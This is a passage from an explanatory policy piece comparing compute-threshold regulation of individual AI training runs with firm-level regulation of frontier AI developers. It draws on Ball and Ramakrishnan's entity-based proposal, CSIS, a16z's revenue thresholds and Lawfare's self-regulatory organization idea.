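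More layers do little about a secret run, though. If run C's developer never registered it, the reviews and the tests during training wouldn't happen, and the scheme would depend on finding 1,700 chips or testing the model after its release. The small runs that most need a review of their subject are also the easiest to leave undeclared.

### Regulating firms instead of runs

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing laws and codes largely agree on what frontier developers should do, such as publishing safety plans and assessing risks, but differ on what to govern. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover companies rather than particular models or uses. Their example threshold would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development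 in the past year or plan to spend that much in the current one. A covered company might have to disclose its riskiest activities, adopt procedures for managing them, or accept close supervision, though Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among these duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on RL. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at code and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. They expect the problems with counting compute to grow. If models keep learning while customers use them, a count of training compute might have to include all the compute used to run them. If a covered model discovers a better training method, it is unclear whether a smaller model trained with that method should be covered too.

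They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after approval, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Some dangers at AI companies, such as the theft of a training method or sabotage by an employee, aren't tied to any one model. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked environments in 2026 supports this point, because it was a failure of company procedure that could affect every model the company trained.

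A firm-level rule also removes the need to decide when a further round of RL has produced a "new model". The company would report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, and whenever it made a decision likely to substantially increase its models' capabilities. Moving compute from RL to longer thinking wouldn't take the company outside the law. It also wouldn't benefit from leaving dangerous abilities untested, which Ball and Ramakrishnan fear would happen if a law covered only models already shown to have them.

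The main weakness is that the trigger misses small firms. A company that spent $6 million on run C with an openly available base model would be far below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that firm-level rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They think strict rules on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient. They are more confident that the rules could handle companies that divide their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be obvious.

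The choice of trigger also affects which firms are covered. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that training cost is hard to measure when several companies train the same model in turn. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, which often spend heavily before they have much revenue, so it has an interest in a revenue trigger. Under such a trigger, a well-funded startup could carry out run A without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model with 10^26 FLOP, or with $100 million of compute, would bring all of a company's activities under the rules. A company that carried out run A would then have to account for its smaller runs too, including any like run C.

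Firm-level coverage determines which firms have duties but not when a particular RL run should stop for a test, so the law or a supervisor would still need a quantity to limit. A self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have legal force, could set that quantity, as such bodies set rules in American securities markets. Lawfare describes a version for AI that would bind all frontier developers, with appeals first to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, or its rules to stifle development. Lawfare argues that careful design of the body's governance, and of its relationship with the supervising agency, can guard against both.
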